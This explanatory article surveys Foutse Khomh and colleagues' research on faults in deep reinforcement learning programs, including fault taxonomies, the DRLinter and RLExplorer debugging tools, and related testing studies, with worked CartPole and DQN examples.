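# Foutse Khomh's research on faults in deep reinforcement learning programs and their mutation testing

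## What is a deep reinforcement learning program, and why are its faults hard to see?

Deep reinforcement learning (deep RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a neural network learns to choose actions by trial and error, guided by numerical rewards. A deep RL program is the code that runs this training. Researchers have used such programs to play video games, control robots and navigate high-altitude balloons. Like any other code, these programs contain mistakes, but a mistake often shows up only as an agent that performs badly, with no crash or error message. Agents can also perform badly when the code is correct.

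Foutse Khomh, a professor of software engineering at Polytechnique Montréal, where he leads the SWAT Lab, has co-authored four papers on these mistakes, though he is first author of none. He and Amin Nikanjam are the only two people named on all four. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam, Morovati and colleagues, 2021) classified real faults reported by developers and introduced DRLinter, a tool that looks for them without running the program. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (Tambon, Majdinasab and colleagues, 2023) introduced RLMutation, a framework that plants faults on purpose to measure how well tests catch them. Later that year, *Common Challenges of Deep Reinforcement Learning Applications Development* (Morovati, Tambon and colleagues, 2023) examined what developers ask about when they get stuck. *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement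 Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (Bouchoucha, Haj Yahmed and colleagues, 2024) introduced a debugger that monitors a program while it trains. A separate team in the United States, Switzerland and Britain then rebuilt the list of faults in *µPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) and compared RLMutation with its own tool.

The acknowledgements of the RLMutation paper list an aerospace research consortium in Québec and four industrial partners (Thales Canada, Bell Textron Canada, CAE and Bombardier), which gives some idea of who wants this kind of testing.

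### The training loop

CartPole, a standard practice problem, is small enough to follow by hand. A pole is hinged to a cart, and the agent has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart left or right. According to the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the state is four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Every step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves too far from the centre, or after 500 steps (200 in the older version).

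Training repeats one short cycle:

1. The agent reads the current state, $s_t$.
2. Its policy, the rule for choosing actions, picks an action $a_t$.
3. The environment carries out the action and returns a reward $r_{t+1}$ and the next state $s_{t+1}$.
4. The program uses this record, at once or later, to adjust the neural network.
5. If the episode has ended, the program resets the environment and starts another. Otherwise the cycle continues from $s_{t+1}$.

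The agent's goal is a high total over the whole episode, with later rewards usually counting for less. The discounted return from step $t$ is

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and rewards after the end of the episode count as zero. Take $\gamma = 0.99$. A CartPole episode of 10 steps then has a return of about 9.6 from its start, and a full episode of 500 steps has about 99.3. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the two returns are 1.998 and 2.0, so the agent would gain next to nothing by balancing the pole for another 490 steps. The program runs equally well with either constant.

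### How a Deep Q-Network learns

Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) introduced the Deep Q-Network (DQN) in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* and trained it on seven Atari games from the raw screen image. The network, or Q-network, takes a state as input and outputs an estimate of $Q(s,a)$ for each action. $Q(s,a)$ is the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing as well as possible afterwards. For CartPole, the network takes four numbers as input and outputs two. If the estimates were right, the program could play well by always taking the action with the larger estimate, which is called the greedy action.

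Getting the estimates right depends on a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of an action should equal the reward it earns now plus the discounted value of the best action available next:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\right]$$

For each recorded step, the program computes a target $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, or just $y = r$ if the step ended the episode. It then changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, $(y - Q(s,a))^2$. Suppose the network's estimate for a push to the left is 39, the push earned a reward of 1, and the larger of the two estimates in the next state is 42. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 42 = 42.58$, so the estimate of 39 is too low by 3.58. Most of this target comes from the 42, which is itself an estimate by the network being trained, whereas in supervised learning somebody has labelled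 each example with the correct answer.

That makes the basic method unstable, so DQN programs include additional components to stabilize it. One is the replay buffer, which stores past steps so that the program can train on random batches of them. Consecutive steps are very similar, and random sampling reduces the similarity within a batch. Mnih and colleagues kept the most recent million frames and trained on batches of 32. Later versions of DQN added a target network, a copy of the Q-network that the program uses to compute $y$ and updates only periodically. Without this copy, every change to the weights would also change the target.

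The agent also has to explore, which means trying actions other than the one with the highest current estimate. DQN uses an epsilon-greedy rule, in which the agent takes a random action with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate. In the Atari experiments, $\epsilon$ started at 1, fell steadily to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there for the remaining nine million.

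### A program that never explored

Nikanjam and colleagues open their paper with a Stack Overflow question (post 47750291) from a developer whose DQN agent for CartPole had settled at a low reward and would not improve. The program had a Q-network and a replay buffer, but the developer had left out exploration. The method that chooses the action passed the state to the network and always took the action with the highest output.

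Python would not raise an exception when running such a method, because nothing in it is illegal. The method returns 0 or 1, both of which are valid pushes, the environment returns a new state and a reward, and the loss is an ordinary number.

The reward can stick when an untrained network, whose outputs are arbitrary, happens to give higher outputs for a push to the left in nearly every state. The cart runs left, the pole soon topples, and the replay buffer fills with pushes to the left. The network can learn fairly accurately from these what pushing left is worth, but it has almost no data on pushing right. Mnih and colleagues describe this kind of feedback loop, in which the current weights determine the next training data, and warn that learning can settle in a poor local minimum or even diverge. They counter it with the replay buffer, which averages over many past behaviours, but this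 could do little for the CartPole agent because its past behaviour was all greedy too.

The agent does not always get stuck on one action. Its estimate for that action may fall below its estimate for the other, and it then tries the other even without a rule for exploring. Nikanjam and colleagues report that some developers rely on the network's output varying enough for this to happen, but consider an explicit rule more effective.

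The accepted answer on Stack Overflow supplied such a rule. Before consulting the network, the corrected method takes a random action with probability

$$\epsilon = 2^{-\text{episode}/30}$$

| Episode | Probability of a random action | Random actions per 100 steps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 90 | 0.125 | 12.5 |
| 300 | about 0.001 | 0.1 |

The agent acts entirely at random in the first episode, and the probability of a random action then halves every 30 episodes. By episode 100 it is just under 0.1, the level at which the Atari agents stayed. The constant 30 suits a quick task. In an environment where learning takes many thousands of episodes, the same constant would nearly end exploration early in training, and Nikanjam and colleagues count a badly chosen exploration rate as a fault in itself.

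In this example, the fault is the missing branch in the method that chooses actions. The symptom is the low, flat reward that the developer complained about. The root cause, which connects the two, is that the agent did not gather enough information about actions that looked worse at the time. People who work in the field also confuse faults with symptoms. When Nikanjam and colleagues asked 19 developers and researchers which faults their list had missed, two of them answered with effects, such as "diverging behaviour and instability". A symptom usually has more than one possible cause. If an agent is still very uncertain about its decisions late in training, Bouchoucha and colleagues suggest that it may have explored too little, or that the program may be miscalculating its gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights).

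### Why nothing looks broken

Standard deep learning trains a model on a fixed data set. A bug may ruin the model, but it doesn't change the data, and the developer can test the model on held-out examples. A deep RL agent produces its own training data, so a fault in the agent makes the data faulty too. Bouchoucha and colleagues point out that an agent that explores poorly will probably fail later, when it meets states it has never seen. Even successful learning changes the data, because a better agent reaches new parts of the environment and may then have to revise its estimates for the old ones. A developer who opened the replay buffer of the greedy CartPole agent would find ordinary CartPole steps and no sign of the ones that were missing.

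The loss is not much help in deep RL, because its trend need not follow the agent's performance. In most deep learning, the loss should fall more or less steadily, and a loss that doesn't fall is a sign of trouble. The greedy agent, however, could well have a tiny loss, since a network that correctly predicts the pole will fall in nine steps is making hardly any error. The loss of an agent that is learning well may rise when the agent first gets far enough to see something new.

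Reward is closer to what the developer cares about, but it fluctuates a lot. Mnih and colleagues plotted average reward during training on two of their games and found the curves so noisy that learning hardly seemed to progress, because a small change in the weights can greatly change which states the agent visits. They got a smoother curve by collecting a fixed set of states with a random policy before training, then tracking the average of the network's highest estimate for each state as it trained. This curve is useful, but it is unreliable for finding bugs because a fault that inflated the network's estimates would also make it rise.

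Ordinary debugging tools are of limited use in such a program. The agent's decision rules are spread over the weights of a neural network rather than written down by anyone, and Bouchoucha and colleagues note that breakpoints are of no use there. Several other parts that the developer has to get right are changing at the same time.

Chance also makes faults hard to see. A random seed is the number from which a program generates all its random choices, including the network's initial weights, and two runs of the same code with different seeds can end very differently. Tambon and colleagues trained 20 agents without planted faults for each combination of algorithm and environment, using a different seed for each agent. On CartPole, where the maximum score is 500, the DQN agents averaged 414 with a standard deviation of 143, while two other common algorithms, PPO and A2C, reached the maximum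 with every seed. Because no episode can score more than 500, a spread that wide means at least one of the 20 DQN agents must have averaged below 200. A developer who trained once and got that agent would look for a bug, even though none had been planted. On LunarLander, a harder task in which the agent lands a spacecraft, DQN averaged 155 with a standard deviation of 84, and even PPO's results varied with the seed.

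One practitioner surveyed by Nikanjam and colleagues wrote that "performance may greatly vary from one seed to another", and another remarked that a run sometimes goes badly just because of bad luck. Good luck is arguably worse for debugging, because it can hide a real fault. Tambon and colleagues observe that an agent trained with a mild planted fault may outscore a fault-free one that started from unfavourable weights. The standard precaution is to repeat the experiment with several seeds before drawing conclusions, but every seed requires a complete training run, which took ten million frames for a single Atari game.

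A developer who is still stuck can ask other people, but that is slow too. Morovati and colleagues found 3,083 Stack Overflow posts about deep RL, and only 927 had an accepted answer. The 70% without one is not far above the 61% that an earlier study found for machine learning in general, and some of the askers had forgotten to mark a good answer as accepted. The gap in waiting times seems wider. Nikanjam and colleagues put the median wait for an accepted answer to a deep RL question at about 13 hours, and compare it with an average of under five hours for difficult deep learning questions. Average waiting times are usually higher than medians, so the real difference is probably larger.

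## What mistakes do developers make in these programs?

Nikanjam and colleagues built the first taxonomy of deep RL faults from Stack Overflow questions and GitHub issues. They searched Stack Overflow for posts tagged "reinforcement-learning" or with the name of one of four frameworks: OpenAI Gym, which supplies standard environments such as CartPole, and Dopamine, Keras-rl and Tensorforce, which supply learning algorithms. The search returned 2,072 posts, and the team kept the 329 that had an accepted answer. They added 432 closed issues from the frameworks' pages on GitHub, where developers share code and report problems with it, for a total of 761 artifacts.

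They then discarded everything that was not about fixing a bug, along with bugs in the frameworks themselves, common programming errors, and faults whose root cause they could not identify. Two authors labelled all the artifacts in the first round. In the second, the other authors proposed changes and the team grouped similar labels into a tree. In the third, they settled the remaining conflicts in a meeting. They found 47 relevant bugs, about 86% of them on Stack Overflow, and kept 27 faults in 11 types.

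Fewer than 4% of the artifacts ended up in the taxonomy, partly because most questions about deep RL are not bug reports. Morovati and colleagues later found that developers ask most often about the theory, how to call a library's functions, and how to design a solution. Requiring accepted answers also excluded some solved questions. Nikanjam and colleagues sampled 207 of the 1,743 posts without an accepted answer and found that 32% contained a correct answer that the asker had never marked. If the sample is representative, the team left out more than 550 solved questions. The taxonomy rests on 27 cases, an average of two or three per type, which is enough to establish that people make these mistakes but far too few to say which mistakes are common.

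The team left out ordinary coding errors, such as storing a state with the wrong data type, because any program can contain them. They also did not collect faults in building and training a neural network, since Humbatova and colleagues had already sorted 375 of those into 92 types. The published tree shows that older taxonomy next to the new one but omits the older one's branch on training data, because a deep RL agent gathers its own data. The two taxonomies overlap in places. For example, Nikanjam and colleagues count a badly chosen learning rate (the size of each change to the weights) as a deep RL fault, although their summary of the older taxonomy lists learning rates too.

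### The 11 types

Three of the fault types involve how the agent interacts with its environment. If the program omits or mistimes the call that carries out an action (*missing stepping the environment*), it loses track of the rewards or the order of the states.

In *missing terminal state*, the program does not notice that an episode has ended, for example because it relies on a framework's default test for the end. This can do a lot of damage in a DQN. When the pole falls in CartPole, the target for that last step should be the reward alone, $y = 1$. A program that misses the fall computes $y = 1 + 0.99 \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ for every step, and the network can satisfy that equation everywhere by giving every action in every state the same estimate:

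$$Q = 1 + 0.99\,Q \quad\Rightarrow\quad Q = \frac{1}{1 - 0.99} = 100$$

With those estimates, dropping the pole looks exactly as good as balancing it.

*Missing reset/close environment* means that the developer fails to reset the environment before a new episode or to close it properly when finished. A reset call in the wrong place can spoil the sequence of states in the next episode. One developer got an error message after forgetting to close the environment at the end of a program that played the Atari game Breakout.

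Two types of fault concern exploration. *Missing exploration* is the fault in the CartPole program that always took the greedy action. *Suboptimal exploration rate* covers programs that explore too much or too little, or that reduce exploration at the wrong speed. In the three real cases of this type that Nikanjam and colleagues describe individually, the recommended fix was to explore less. If an agent still takes many random actions late in training, those actions interrupt its good play and keep its rewards low.

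The largest group, with four types, concerns the updating of networks:

- *Wrong update rule* means that the formula for learning from new experience is incorrect or badly tuned. If a DQN program left out the value of the next state, for instance, the agent would learn to care only about the next reward, which in CartPole is always 1.
- *Suboptimal network update frequency* often involves the target network. If the program refreshes this copy too often, the learning targets shift almost as fast as they would without it. If it refreshes the copy too rarely, the Q-network trains on stale estimates. Two developers with this fault reported unstable learning and a rising loss, and the advice to both was to increase the update frequency.
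- *Wrong network update* means that the program updates the wrong network, updates the right one incorrectly, or omits the update. A target network that never received an update would keep its arbitrary initial weights, and the program would go on computing targets from them.
- *Wrong calculation of gradients* is a particular risk in algorithms that train several networks together. Actor-critic methods, for example, train one network to choose actions and another to judge them. A program may then compute the gradients of one network with respect to the weights of the other, so that the training step no longer improves what it should.

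Morovati and colleagues show code with a problem similar to the last of these. The developer converts the policy network's output to an ordinary array before choosing an action, which discards the record of operations the software needs to calculate the gradient.

The remaining two types are in the network's output layer. *Wrong output* means that the layer does not suit the environment or the algorithm. A DQN for CartPole with only one output, for example, would always make the same greedy choice. *Wrong activation for output* means that the layer applies an unsuitable function to its final numbers. Nikanjam and colleagues give the example of a sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. The correct estimates in CartPole can be as high as 99, and every target is at least 1. Training would therefore push both outputs towards 1 in every state, and the agent could hardly tell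 its actions apart.

Few of these faults stop a program. Nikanjam and colleagues list the symptoms of 11 real cases. Seven are "bad performance", two are unstable learning with a growing loss, and two are errors.

### What practitioners recognised

To check the taxonomy, the team invited 210 people who had contributed to reinforcement learning projects on GitHub or answered questions on Stack Overflow. Nineteen replied, 11 developers and eight researchers, with a median of one to three years' experience in deep RL. For each type of fault, they said whether they had encountered it and, if so, whether it was minor or major and easy or hard to fix.

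| Fault type | Had met it | Called it major and hard to fix |
|---|---|---|
| Missing stepping the environment | 37% | 5% |
| Missing terminal state | 58% | 5% |
| Missing reset/close environment | 63% | 0% |
| Missing exploration | 89% | 63% |
| Suboptimal exploration rate | 89% | 42% |
| Wrong update rule | 89% | 32% |
| Suboptimal network update frequency | 84% | 37% |
| Wrong network update | 84% | 37% |
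| Wrong calculation of gradients | 68% | 16% |
| Wrong output | 47% | 5% |
| Wrong activation for output | 58% | 0% |

Nikanjam and colleagues report that 71% of the answers were "yes" on average, though the figures in their table average closer to 70%. Seventeen of the 19 respondents had encountered missing exploration, and 12 called it both major and hard to fix. Seven had encountered missing stepping, the fewest for any fault type.

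Every type of fault was familiar to at least seven people who had no part in building the taxonomy, which is decent support for such a small set of cases. The percentages are of limited use because each person accounts for five percentage points, and someone who has encountered a fault once counts the same as someone who encounters it every week. The authors also concede that describing the faults to participants may have influenced their answers.

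In the comments, besides the complaints about random seeds, several participants said they found deep RL frameworks too complicated because of their modular design and preferred to write everything themselves. One wrote that this seemed "the only way to have full control of what's going on". Another was "a huge advocate for single-file implementations", which are easier to debug and inspect.

### A second taxonomy with a different aim

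The faults developers can introduce depend on how much of the code they write themselves. Developers who write a DQN from scratch have to get the update rule, the target network and the gradients right. A mature library provides these, but developers who use its DQN still have to choose the settings and connect it to a suitable environment.

Thomas and colleagues built their taxonomy with library users in mind. They started from 2,787 artifacts, 1,120 from GitHub and 1,667 from Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, and arrived at 48 fault types. Only six of the 11 types in the first taxonomy are among them. Five kept their names, and "suboptimal exploration rate" became "suboptimal exploration decay" because the fault lies in how quickly the program reduces exploration over time.

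Each of the other five types dropped out for at least one of the following reasons:

- The fault affects only people who re-implement an algorithm, and has no counterpart in the use of a reinforcement learning framework.
- The fault is a general deep learning fault and not specific to reinforcement learning.
- The posts that Thomas and colleagues collected contain no evidence of the fault, for example because the relevant ones ask how to do something and do not describe an actual problem.
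- The fault is a generic coding error.
- The associated post does not refer to any code that implements the agent.

The first of these reasons reflects a choice about what to study. Mistakes in hand-written algorithms still count, and the survey participants who like to write their own code can still make them. Developers may also still make a mistake that doesn't appear in a new collection of posts.

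The other objections are harder to answer, because Nikanjam and colleagues had themselves set out to exclude generic coding errors and general deep learning faults. The two teams evidently applied those exclusions differently. When a fault type is based on only two or three posts, the evidence for it is much weaker if one of them contains no agent code. The first taxonomy is best read as a list of things that can go wrong in a program written largely by hand, and even for such programs, some entries have little evidence.

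### Is a badly designed reward a fault?

Three survey participants thought the list was missing something about how developers define the problem, including the reward function, the code that decides how much reward each step earns. One said it was difficult to define rewards for new environments so that the agent learns efficiently. Nikanjam and colleagues set these comments aside as "not directly related to faults in DRL programs".

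There is a case for that decision, because a program may compute the reward as its developer intended and still produce a useless agent if the intended reward was a poor choice. Suppose an agent has to reach a goal quickly, but the developer only rewards it for arriving and doesn't penalize it for each step. The code does what the developer intended, so a tool that inspects it has no standard to check it against.

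But developers looking at a bad agent cannot separate the two so clearly, and later work moved towards the survey participants' view. Morovati and colleagues gave rewards their own category among the challenges of deep RL. It includes the missing time penalty and a question from a developer who wanted an agent to play Flappy Bird from the screen image but did not know how to turn the image into a reward. The same study also has a category, absent from the 11 types, for settings such as the discount factor. In one post, the loss kept increasing and the agent was not learning. The accepted answer attributed this to a discount factor of 1.0, which means no discounting.

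Thomas and colleagues went further and made the reward function a main category of their fault taxonomy. This seems right for developers who use libraries, because the reward function is often one of the few substantial pieces of code they still write.

### Problems after training

Some problems arise only when developers deploy a trained agent. In *Deploying Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2023), Haj Yahmed, Abbassi and colleagues, including Khomh and Nikanjam, studied 357 Stack Overflow posts about moving trained agents to servers, mobile and embedded devices, web browsers and game engines. They sorted the posts into 31 challenges in 11 categories. These challenges, which are distinct from faults, range from conceptual questions to incompatible library versions and lost connections between an agent and its environment.

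Setting up the deployment infrastructure accounts for 21% of the posts, and preparing the environment for 14%. But 81% of the 21 researchers and practitioners in the team's survey had struggled with the environment, and 48% with the infrastructure, so the number of posts is a poor guide to how widespread a problem is. The median wait for an accepted answer was 22.6 hours, compared with 8.8 hours for a sample of other deep RL questions. One survey participant mentioned the difficulty of matching the training environment to the one in which the agent will work, which was missing from the taxonomy.

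### Software that trains language models

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models. The model writes an answer, a program or another model scores it, and the training code changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This software is newer than any of the programs in the 2021 taxonomy, and no one appears to have published a comparable taxonomy of its faults. The closest systematic study, *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (2025), covers 308 resolved bugs in three frameworks for training and running large models, but most of what those frameworks do is not reinforcement learning. So the evidence on whether the fault types in the 2021 taxonomy recur comes from individual bugs and practitioners' experience.

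Faults in updating networks also recur in software that other programs depend on. To train a large model, a program often splits each batch of examples into micro-batches that fit in memory, adds up their gradients, and then changes the weights once. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training framework, that silently dropped some of the micro-batches, so the weights still changed but training used only part of the data. The bug also affected libraries that rely on DeepSpeed, including TRL and OpenRLHF, which train language models by reinforcement learning. OpenRLHF had a second bug that incorrectly weighted the losses from different batches.

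Together these bugs distorted published research. Five methods that mix learning from worked examples with reinforcement learning had appeared to beat the usual sequence, in which the model learns first from examples and then by reinforcement. The bugs had weakened the results of the examples-only stage used as the baseline. Once both were fixed, the usual sequence beat all five methods on mathematics problems of the kind used in training. Nikanjam and colleagues would not have classed either bug as a fault in a deep RL program, because they excluded bugs in the frameworks. That exclusion matters more as developers rely on shared libraries for more of the algorithm, because one mistake in a library can affect everyone who uses it.

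The exploration faults have a looser counterpart in language models, which usually explore by sampling, so the same question can produce different answers. A common training method called GRPO compares the rewards of several answers to one question. If every answer is wrong and earns zero, the program learns nothing from the comparison. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on this kind of training, has a chapter on this problem and another on runs that are "Stable but Not Learning". The traps Verma lists include counting a missing reward as zero, which makes an unscored answer look like a wrong one, and letting padding (filler that makes answers equally long) enter the loss, neither of which stops the program.

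Reward faults are the most prominent. In many of these systems the reward comes from a verifier, a program that extracts the model's answer and checks it, such as by comparing a number with the correct solution or running tests on code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) classifies realistic bugs in such verifiers. One verifier accepts the first number in a response, even if the model later reaches a different answer. Another treats printed text as proof that a program works. In controlled experiments, simple search or optimization in the style of reinforcement learning could reliably find wrong answers that these bugs rewarded. These bugs are program faults, despite the old objection that reward design is a separate matter, because the developer knows which answers are correct and the code rewards others.

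## Can a tool find the faults automatically?

Some faults in the taxonomy are visible in the source code. For example, the greedy CartPole program has no exploration code, and a reader who knows what a DQN should contain can notice this without running the program. Nikanjam and colleagues built DRLinter to check source code for such faults automatically.

### How DRLinter reads a program

DRLinter turns a program into a graph and searches the graph for missing or wrong parts, in four steps:

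1. Parse the Python script into an abstract syntax tree, which records the structure of the code and leaves out fine detail.
2. Search the tree for the calls to OpenAI Gym and TensorFlow that reveal the program's main parts, and build a graph with a node for each part and an edge for each connection.
3. Apply the detection rules, one per fault type, using GROOVE, an existing tool for transforming graphs. A rule that matches adds a fault code to the graph, and GROOVE stops when no rule applies any more.
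4. Collect the fault codes and print a description of each fault.

The graph has to fit a meta-model, a general plan of a DQN program with two parts, the environment and the DQN. The environment part covers initialization, steps, the end of an episode, and resetting or closing. The DQN part covers the Q-network, the target network, exploration, and settings such as the size of the replay buffer. The meta-model doesn't depend on a particular library, so a developer could extend DRLinter to DQN programs written with other libraries by changing how it builds the graph and keeping the rules.

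Each rule has three parts. For the fault "missing stepping the environment", they are:

| Part of the rule | Content |
|---|---|
| Left-hand side (must be in the graph) | A program node with an initialized environment |
| Negative condition (must not be in the graph) | A step node right after the initialization |
| Right-hand side (the graph afterwards) | The same nodes, plus a node with the code for this fault |

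Suppose a developer creates a CartPole environment but forgets the call that carries out an action. The graph has a program node and an initialized environment, so the rule's left-hand side matches. No step node follows the initialization, so the negative condition does not block the rule, and GROOVE adds the fault node. In a correct program, the step node is present, so the negative condition blocks the rule.

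The same approach works for anything a developer has left out entirely. It works less well for badly chosen values, such as a poor exploration rate. A rule can compare the value with a limit, but the right value depends on the environment, so Nikanjam and colleagues treat a report of such a fault as a reason to investigate and leave the repair to the developer.

### How well DRLinter did

To test DRLinter, one team member wrote a DQN program that solved CartPole, and another planted faults in it that imitated real ones. DRLinter found the faults in all 15 resulting programs, though the team used them mainly to debug the tool.

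The team also had 11 real faulty programs, six of which used libraries and versions that DRLinter could handle. In those six, it found 75% of the faults that the accepted answers had identified (its recall) and reported no others, which gave it a precision of 100%. With so few programs, 75% probably means six faults out of eight. Each check took about 1.7 seconds on average, nearly all of it in GROOVE.

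The 75% applies only to the six real programs. In the abstract, it comes straight after a mention of 21 synthetic and real programs, so a reader could easily take it as the result for all 21. A combined figure would be higher, since DRLinter missed nothing in the synthetic programs.

The six real programs are also weak evidence of how well DRLinter would work on new code, because its rules follow a taxonomy built partly from those same programs. The six programs cover only four fault types: missing terminal state, missing reset or close, missing exploration, and suboptimal exploration rate, which accounts for three of them. Every test program contained a fault, so the perfect precision does little to show how often DRLinter would raise a false alarm on a correct program.

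DRLinter works only on DQN programs written with Gym and TensorFlow. It has no rule for wrongly calculated gradients, and its meta-model leaves out the layers of the neural networks. It also cannot detect faults that show up only during training, which Nikanjam and colleagues named as the next problem to work on.

### RLExplorer: checking the training run

Bouchoucha and colleagues addressed that problem with RLExplorer, which a developer attaches to a program with a few lines of code. During training, RLExplorer records rewards, states, actions and network weights, and runs a set of checks on them at regular intervals. If a check fails, it prints a warning with likely causes and suggested remedies.

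Four of its checks give an idea of how it works:

- **Exploration rate.** RLExplorer warns if the rate does not change steadily in one direction, or if its second derivative, which measures how sharply the curve bends, exceeds 0.22. If RLExplorer compares successive recorded values, an exponentially falling rate would have to lose roughly 40% at each one to exceed this limit. The rate in the corrected CartPole program loses about 2% per episode.
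- **Sudden changes of behaviour.** After two successive updates of the network, RLExplorer compares the outputs for the same batch of states. It warns if the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, is 0.1 or more.
- **Repeated actions.** More than 10 identical actions in an episode count as a sign that the agent is stuck. An agent that only ever pushes the CartPole cart to the left may drop the pole too soon to reach this limit.
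- **Uncertainty.** RLExplorer adds dropout to the network, which randomly switches off some of its units, and runs the same input through it several times. It warns if the outputs have an average standard deviation above 0.5. That is a small spread for a network whose correct outputs approach 99, as they do in CartPole, and a large one for a network whose outputs stay below 1.

Bouchoucha and colleagues set the default limits by trial and error and by consulting experts, but users can change these limits. Some checks run only in the first or last 20% of episodes, because behaviour that is normal early on, such as wildly varying rewards, is suspicious later.

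Most of the checks detect symptoms, so the developer still has to find the fault that caused them. One check comes closer to the fault by recalculating the DQN's learning targets from the standard formula and comparing them with the targets in the program.

### Ten faults out of twelve

To build a test set, the team searched Stack Overflow and found 426 suitable posts with code and an accepted answer. After discarding programs that were incomplete, that crashed or that they could not reproduce, they had 11 programs with 12 faults. RLExplorer's diagnosis agreed with the accepted answer for 10 of the 12 faults (83%). It lengthened the runs by 16% on average (range 3% to 25%). The slowdown is modest, but developers get no warning until they start training, and these programs took just over an hour on average.

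RLExplorer supports a wider range of algorithms than DRLinter, but this test provides little evidence of that. Nine of the 11 programs run CartPole, and ten use DQN or a close variant. The other uses REINFORCE and contained one of the two faults that RLExplorer missed, an error in calculating the discounted reward. RLExplorer did warn that the agent was still uncertain and that the reward was far below the maximum, so the developer would at least have known that something was wrong.

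RLExplorer also warned of problems that the posts did not mention. On the greedy CartPole program, for instance, it reported the missing exploration, but also abnormal randomness in the choice of actions and high uncertainty. Bouchoucha and colleagues checked the extra warnings by hand and judged them relevant to the main fault, which is plausible for the CartPole program. But they did not measure false alarms systematically, and they acknowledge that some checks may fire during normal training. If false alarms were frequent, developers would lose much of the time the tool was meant to save.

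### Fifteen people with and without the tool

The team also planted five faults in a CartPole program and asked 15 people with experience in deep RL to find them. The faults were poor initial weights, poor initial biases, choosing actions with the target network, never updating the target network, and an exploration rate that fell too fast. Participants had 15 minutes to debug the program by hand and then 10 minutes with RLExplorer.

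The 15 participants found an average of 0.87 of the five faults by hand and a further 3.13 with RLExplorer, which Bouchoucha and colleagues summarize as 3.6 times as many. Six participants found none by hand, but everyone found at least one with the tool, and seven had found all five by the end.

That ratio is hard to interpret because manual debugging always came first. Participants had already studied the program for 15 minutes when they started RLExplorer, and might have found more faults without it. The order also put the tool at a disadvantage, since any fault a participant had already found no longer counted. The team gave everyone the same introduction to the program and allowed less time with the tool, but neither step separates the tool's effect from that of extra practice. Separating them would have required a second group that spent another 10 minutes debugging manually.

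The team had also marked where the faults were in the code, so participants only had to work out what was wrong, while a developer with a real program has to find the place first. All five faults were also of kinds that RLExplorer checks for. The difference in results is large enough that the warnings probably helped, but I would not expect a factor of 3.6 on an unfamiliar program with unknown faults.

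### The same program in both tests

Four of DRLinter's six real programs are also in RLExplorer's test set. Two more of RLExplorer's test programs are among the 11 that Nikanjam and colleagues collected, so the two evaluations rely heavily on the same few posts.

One of the shared programs, from Stack Overflow post 49035549, trains a DQN to play the Atari game Pong. The post's accepted answer identifies an exploration problem and missing activation functions in the network. Both tools found only the exploration problem. DRLinter has no information about the network's layers. Bouchoucha and colleagues left this kind of check to existing tools for ordinary neural networks, so a developer would have needed a third tool to find both problems.

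The two papers describe the exploration fault differently. Nikanjam and colleagues list decreasing the exploration rate as the recommended fix, while Bouchoucha and colleagues say the rate falls too quickly, which would normally call for more exploration. Both count their tool's result as correct. A warning about exploration is useful either way, but it may leave the developer unsure whether the agent should explore more or less.

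### Comparing programs that should behave alike

Both tools depend on a list of possible faults that someone has to write. Differential testing avoids this by running several programs that should do the same thing and looking for differences. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) applied it to five libraries' versions of PPO, a widely used algorithm that trains the policy directly. They gave all five versions the same settings and trained five agents per version on each of 56 Atari games, for a total of 1,400 training runs. The whole study took about 10,000 GPU hours.

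With three of the versions, half the agents scored higher than a professional human tester, while fewer than 15% did with the other two. The three good versions were about equal overall but differed significantly from one another in nine games. Chance alone would produce about three such differences in 56 games at the team's 5% threshold, so a few of the nine may be noise. But four have p-values below 0.001, which chance is very unlikely to explain.

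The team then read the code of the three good versions to find out why. One of them, Baselines, allowed longer episodes than the other two, which stopped at 108,000 frames. On the game Atlantis, its average score was about 2.1 million, compared with 0.9 million for each of the others. When the team gave Baselines the same limit, its score fell to 0.85 million, and the differences disappeared in three of the nine games. Two other discrepancies, in how the libraries limit and average gradients, did not matter. After the team reported the results, developers of the other two libraries found two more discrepancies that might explain the remaining six games. The developers of Tianshou, one of the two poor performers, traced its low scores to a misleading code example.

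These discrepancies can also affect research. Hundal and colleagues repeated three experiments by Islam and colleagues (2017) on the best settings for an algorithm called DDPG. They used a different library's version of DDPG, and two of the three conclusions changed.

Differential testing can reveal a problem nobody has thought of, but it does not show which program is wrong, or whether any of them is. For example, when two programs limit episodes to different lengths, neither limit is a mistake in itself. The method also misses errors that every version shares, and a developer who has written a new reward function has nothing to compare it with.

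### Comparing two records of one run

A comparison that takes far fewer resources is possible within a single program. The environment often runs in a separate process from the trainer (the code that updates the policy), and data can change on the way between them. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, planted up to 23 faults of this kind in four simulated control tasks. Some replaced an observation with the one from the previous step, and others set a reward to zero. Each fault altered anything from a single value to every value it could reach.

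Checking whether the reward had risen enough during training caught at most 10% of faulty runs, unless the fault altered every value. Comparing the final reward with those of ten fault-free runs caught at most 21%. In one extreme case, a fault set every reward to zero in the task Pendulum, where rewards are always zero or negative. The log showed a perfect score, but the agents actually scored between −1,196 and −1,639.

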